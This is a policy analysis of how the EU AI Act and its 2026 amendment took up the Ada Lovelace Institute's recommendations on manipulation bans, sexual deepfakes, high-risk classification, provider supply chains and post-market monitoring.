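Recommendation 10 addressed the 2021 proposal's bans on manipulation. These covered "subliminal" techniques and the exploitation of people's age or disability, but only where physical or psychological harm was likely. A betting app, for example, might predict when a man in debt is most likely to gamble and send him an offer at that moment. The draft would probably not have protected him, because he could see the offer, his debt is neither age nor disability, and his loss would be financial.

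The institute wanted to drop the word "subliminal", recognise more kinds of vulnerability, such as depression and addiction, and count economic damage as harm. The Act keeps the word but adds "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", so the ban can apply even if the person is aware of the techniques. It also protects people in "a specific social or economic situation", and it replaces physical or psychological harm with "significant harm", which recital 29 extends to financial interests. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a scam that causes older people financial harm in *Prohibited practices*.

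Recommendation 10 is adopted, since the new wording largely has the effect the institute wanted. The betting app could now fall under the ban if it exploits the man's debts and his losses are significant. Small losses would not be enough, and the text does not mention addiction.

### The 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes

The 2026 amendment went beyond the briefing's proposals by adding two bans, one on AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent and one on those that produce child sexual abuse material. The immediate cause was public outrage early in 2026 over non-consensual nudes made with the chatbot Grok, according to Free Malaysia Today's *EU strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) supported a ban because existing law mainly dealt with the spread of such images on platforms, not with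 the tools that make them.

The ban on intimate images covers realistic video and audio as well as pictures, but only of an identifiable person. Consent must be explicit and specific to the image. The ban does not cover cartoonish depictions, or edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown. Child sexual abuse material is banned regardless of consent and even if the child is not real, though police investigations and safety tests can be lawful.

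A provider breaks the law by marketing a system intended to make such material. It also does so if two conditions are both met:

- The system's design, training or features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse.

An app sold for undressing people in photographs is banned because of its purpose. A general image generator is banned if ordinary users can repeatedly obtain such pictures with simple requests and the provider has no adequate filters. A one-off result, or one that requires users to rebuild the model, would probably not trigger the ban. For this kind of harm, the law holds providers responsible for foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, as the institute argued it should more broadly.

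It is less clear how good the safeguards must be. The article requires them to "reliably prevent" the material, but recital 12 of the European Union's amendment accepts state-of-the-art measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, such as refusal training, content filters and abuse detection. The law lets providers choose their methods, although Euronews reported that developers must build permanent safety blocks into their core software. What is reasonable also depends on how providers release a system, which matters for open-source developers because they cannot recall downloaded copies. Deployers break the ban only if they set out to make such material.

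The two new bans have applied since 2 December 2026. Authorities have been able to enforce the original bans since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. About a year after those bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the overview in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series.

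## High-risk systems: how they are chosen and who answers for them over time

The high-risk level covers far more AI systems than the bans do. Recommendations 5, 11, 12 and 15 concern which systems belong at this level. Recommendations 3, 4 and 13 concern who is responsible for a system as it passes between organisations and takes on new uses.

### Criteria that a court can review

Under recommendation 5, the law would set criteria for each risk level, which the 2021 proposal lacked, and the Commission would explain how it had applied them to each system. The Ada Lovelace Institute expected this to move emotion recognition and deepfakes to a higher level. The criteria would also give courts a standard to apply, since under the draft a company could argue only about what the list's wording covered.

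Edwards suggested taking the criteria from Article 7 of the draft, which listed what the Commission would have to consider when adding a use to Annex III, such as how severe the harm might be and whether people could avoid the system. Her version went further than the briefing's because each provider would apply the criteria to its own system, ideally with a third party certifying the result. The Commission replied that a fixed list gives certainty, and Edwards herself conceded that providers could game a self-assessment. These are good objections to her version but not to the briefing's, because the legislators could publish a fixed list and still give reasons for it.

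The Act partly adopts recommendation 5. Article 7 contains eleven criteria for adding a use to the high-risk list, three more than the draft had, and a new test for removing one. A court can check the Commission's changes to the list against these rules, but the rules do not govern the original list, which the legislators wrote, or the bans.

### Adding new areas to the list

The 2021 proposal let the Commission add uses to Annex III, but only within the annex's eight existing areas. Article 7(1)(a) of the Act keeps this limit. For example, the Commission could probably add home insurance, because the essential services area already includes life and health insurance, but it could not add companion chatbots for lonely people, because no area covers them.

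Recommendation 11 would remove the limit. It would also let the public suggest systems for the list and require the Commission to respond with reasons.

The limit is based on Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows a law to delegate to the Commission only the power to supplement or amend its "non-essential" elements. The Court of Justice treats a rule as essential if it requires a political choice between conflicting interests. Adding home insurance when health insurance is already covered is a small step, but bringing a whole new field under the high-risk rules looks more like a political choice.

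The institute could reply, with some force, that the Commission would have little freedom, since a new use must pose at least as much risk as those already listed. It could also point out that the Parliament or the Council can block an addition within three months, but this argument is weaker, because a right to object does not make an essential element non-essential. Simply deleting the limit, as the briefing proposed, could have been challenged in court.

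The Act instead requires the European Commission to assess the list every year, according to *Article 112* on the Commission's site about the law. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also report on whether Annex III needs new areas. The AI Office must develop a "participative" method for these reviews, but nobody has a right to a reasoned response. Only the Parliament and the Council can add an area, by amending the Act, so the Act does not adopt recommendation 11.

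Amending the Act can be slow, since the original law took more than three years. But the 2026 amendment took less than eight months from proposal to adoption, and it included two bans that followed a scandal early that year. An amendment to address a harm that attracts less attention could take much longer.

### Systemic and environmental risk

Recommendation 12 would require the Commission to consider systemic and environmental harm when it extends the list of high-risk systems. Systemic harm affects society as a whole, and the institute's examples include misinformation.

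Article 7(2) of the Act mentions neither. The closest criterion is whether harm could "disproportionately affect a particular group of persons". The Commission must consider a system's benefits for "society at large", but only its harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. A news-recommendation system could therefore get credit for informing the public, while damage to public debate would count only if someone could describe it as a violation of fundamental rights. The Act does not adopt recommendation 12.

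Omitting the environment is easier to defend. Energy use depends mainly on a model's size and how often people run it, not on what it is used for, so high-risk requirements such as human oversight would do little to reduce it. The Act addresses energy separately, by requiring providers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy consumption. In the April 2024 analysis published by AlgorithmWatch, the coalition of rights groups called this a "tentative first step" and wanted rules on water and minerals too.

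### Chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition

Recommendation 15 would abolish the limited-risk level, which covered chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition. The institute expected all three to qualify as high-risk or unacceptable under its criteria. It gave reasons for deepfakes and emotion recognition but none for chatbots. Treating every chatbot as high-risk would subject a restaurant's booking assistant to the same requirements as exam-scoring software.

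The Act keeps and extends the disclosure duties, which are now in Article 50. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The European Union's 2026 amendment gave providers with systems on the market before August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply.

Emotion recognition is the only one of the three technologies that has moved entirely into the high-risk category, and the duty to disclose still applies to its legal uses. The institute wanted both high-risk status and disclosure for all three, so the Act partly adopts recommendation 15.

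### Providers who classify their own systems

The negotiators also added an exemption that the institute had opposed in 2023. Under Article 6(3), which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces from the consolidated text, a provider can decide that a system covered by Annex III is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm. The system must do at least one of the following:

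- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment

A system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate them automatically, is always high-risk. A program that ranks job applicants therefore cannot use the exemption, but one that converts their CVs into a common format probably can.

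The coalition of rights groups said that heavy lobbying by industry had turned classification into "a self-regulatory exercise". This is partly right, because the provider makes the first decision without the outside check that Edwards suggested. But the provider must document its reasons and register the system. A market surveillance authority can overrule the decision and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

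An authority can act only if it notices the mistake, and the 2026 amendment made mistakes harder for outsiders to spot. It removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the register, leaving only the condition the provider relies on. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but the public cannot. Nor can the public see the entries for migration or police systems.

The exemption also weakens the certainty that a fixed list was supposed to provide. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society organisations. Companies liked the idea of regulating by risk but had trouble telling which level applied to them, and one civil society organisation saw a loophole for software used in the courts. The researchers chose the participants, and an AI industry association supported the study, so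 it is better evidence that the confusion exists than of how common it is. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, but they are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say (datalawgy, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*).

### Intended and foreseeable purposes

The provider defines a system's intended purpose, so it could avoid duties by describing its product narrowly. Recommendation 3 would replace "intended purpose" with "reasonably foreseeable purpose". Under recommendation 4, using a system beyond that purpose would count as a "substantial modification" and make the deployer responsible as a provider.

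The institute gives the example of pattern-recognition software that a developer first built to identify pastries in bakeries and later adapted to detect cancer cells. The software poses minimal risk in a bakery, but it would usually be a high-risk medical device when used for diagnosis.

This example supports recommendation 4 better than recommendation 3. A company that supplies bakeries could hardly foresee a cancer test, so the scanner would stay at the lowest level under either definition. If a court ruled that any use of pattern recognition was foreseeable, the company would have to meet medical requirements before selling to a bakery. It makes more sense to place those requirements on whoever adapts the scanner for hospitals.

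Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk is now its provider. The equivalent rule in the 2021 proposal, Article 28, covered a change of purpose only if the system was already high-risk, so it could have missed ordinary systems that became high-risk through a new use.

The Act does not adopt recommendation 3, because Article 3(12) still defines intended purpose by what the provider states. It partly adopts recommendation 4. A new use can transfer the provider's duties, but Article 3(23) still defines a substantial modification by what the provider planned and assessed rather than what it could have foreseen.

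Foreseeability is hardest to apply to general-purpose models. The developer of a large language model can foresee that some customers will use it to sort CVs, others to mark essays and others to write recipes. If the riskiest foreseeable use decided the category, every such model would be high-risk. But the developer could not meet the requirements for each use because it cannot check, for example, whether its data represent job applicants it knows nothing about. A participant from the forklift maker Jungheinrich told Hacker and colleagues that this was a "chicken-and-egg problem" because a provider cannot give deployers all the information they need without knowing how they will use the system.

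A foreseeability test works better when the law names the outcome to prevent, as the 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes does. It also works in rules about precautions. The AI Act, like the 2021 proposal, requires providers of high-risk systems to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in their risk management.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply regardless of how the models are used. Providers must document their models and give information to companies that build on them. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they are among the most powerful.

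### A chain of providers

Edwards illustrated the problem of shared responsibility with an example supply chain. An academic publishes a method for training models, and a start-up uses it to offer a trained model for free. A cloud company builds the model into a paid software service, which a government department buys for a public service, such as assessing benefit claims. The system becomes high-risk only at this last step. The department may have no access to the model or its training data, and no right to change them. The earlier suppliers can say they never intended a high-risk use.

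Edwards wanted providers and deployers of general-purpose systems to share responsibility, and deployers to have compulsory access to training or testing data. She criticised the Council's November 2021 draft for placing the duties on the deployer and releasing the large technology companies that controlled the underlying system. The Act also makes one organisation the provider, but obliges others to help. If the cloud company sold a general service and the department turned it into a benefits tool, the duties would be roughly as follows.

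| Link in the chain | Duty under the Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Academic who publishes the method | Probably none, if the licence is free and open-source |
| Start-up that supplies the model | Written agreement on information and access (Article 25(4)), plus the separate rules if it is a general-purpose model |
| Cloud company that sells the service | Help for the new provider (Article 25(2)), unless it has ruled out high-risk use |
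| Government department | All the duties of a provider |

The 2026 amendment made the duty to help more specific. The original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. A provider that fails to do so can now be fined. Hacker and colleagues had proposed a similar list in 2025, when the Act set no specific fine for breaking this duty.

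The exemption for providers that rule out high-risk use is fair to the maker of a pastry scanner, which should not have to help with medical certification. But a cloud company could rule out high-risk use in every contract. The department would then have all the duties and no right to the company's help, which is close to the situation Edwards described.

The duty also applies only to companies that supplied a complete AI system. Hacker and colleagues wanted it to cover companies that supply only a general-purpose model, but the amendment did not extend it. These model suppliers must sign a written agreement about information and access, but a small firm has little power to negotiate with a large developer. In Edwards's chain, the department might never have dealt with the start-up.

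### Checks while a system is in use

Recommendation 13 would require "impact evaluations" of every high-risk system. Deployers would carry them out with the provider's help, at intervals set by the Commission. The institute argued that a system can pass tests for bias in a laboratory and still discriminate in use. For example, software that predicts reoffending may use postcodes as a stand-in for race, even if its training data meet the legal standard.

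The institute said that all the requirements for high-risk systems applied before sale, which was true of the chapter it cited but not of the whole draft. Article 61 of the 2021 proposal required providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and deployers had to report serious incidents. Edwards acknowledged the reporting duty but considered it insufficient and unenforceable, because deployers had little incentive to comply.

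The institute's proposal would still have added impact evaluations showing what a product does to people in a particular place, whereas a provider's monitoring mainly shows whether it continues to meet the legal requirements across all its customers. For instance, credit-scoring software might perform well overall while one bank used it in a way that excluded most applicants from a poor district.

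The Act keeps the provider's monitoring duty, now in Article 72. The 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for the monitoring plan and replaced it with guidance, due by 2 September 2027. Deployers must monitor how a system operates and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

Article 27 requires some deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. It does not apply to most private employers, even though hiring software can also discriminate. Hacker and colleagues argued that the article should cover either all private deployers of high-risk systems or none. Deployers must update the assessment if they consider it out of date, but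 need not repeat it at regular intervals.

The coalition of rights groups welcomed the assessment but found three faults in it. Deployers must list the risks but do not have to prevent them or decide whether they are acceptable. Deployers do not have to consult the people affected. The public cannot see the results for police and migration authorities. The first fault is the most serious, because a deployer could accurately describe a discriminatory effect and still comply with Article 27, though discrimination law would still apply. The 2026 amendment lets deployers reuse parts of their data-protection assessments and provides for a questionnaire. This saves work but increases the danger, which Hacker and colleagues had already identified, that the assessment becomes a box-ticking exercise.

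The Act partly adopts recommendation 13. It requires continuous monitoring and, for some deployers, an initial assessment, but no regular evaluation of effects on people.

Hacker and colleagues would instead remove deployers' general monitoring duties where tort law, the law on compensation for harm, already requires the same care. Tort law is more flexible and covers all AI systems. But it usually depends on an injured person bringing a case, and a rejected borrower rarely has enough information to do so. A public authority can enforce a monitoring duty without waiting for her to sue.

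### The objection that the Act already asks too much

Some critics think the Act was already too demanding without the rest of the institute's proposals. When negotiators reached their agreement in December 2023, DOT Europe (2023), an association of internet companies, complained of a "significant departure" from the risk-based approach. It gave no examples, but it probably meant the new rules for general-purpose models, because they apply regardless of use. One reply, based on Edwards's chain, is that without duties for the companies that control the models, the smaller organisations that use them would be responsible for systems they cannot inspect.

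Legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes a more detailed case in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems. She thinks the 2026 amendment mostly bought time. Technical standards are unfinished, and they are meant to cover fields as different as healthcare and policing. Few organisations are qualified to do the outside assessments that some products need. She argues that complicated rules favour companies with plenty of lawyers and money, and do not necessarily protect fundamental rights better.

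Caroli's *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* had already answered part of this argument. Standards are voluntary, and companies can show compliance in other ways, so the Act can legally apply without them. She considers the member states' delay in setting up enforcement more important. Her legal point is correct, but it does little to help a small company, which must work out for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy means. Hacker and colleagues show why this is difficult. A medical test that declares every patient healthy is 99% accurate if only one patient in a hundred is ill.

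The 2026 amendment delayed the high-risk rules and, at least for regulated products, narrowed them. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, the rules would usually not cover software that shortens waiting times for a lift, but would cover software that controls the lift's brakes. The amendment also moved machinery out of most of the Act and into its own safety law, which must contain comparable AI requirements by August 2028.

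Raposo's objection is a strong argument against the institute's proposals to classify chatbots as high-risk and to judge systems by every foreseeable use, since either would have brought many more companies under rules that they already struggle to apply. It is a weak argument against the proposal to publish reasons for the high-risk list, which would have placed almost no burden on companies and might have helped them understand which systems the list covers.
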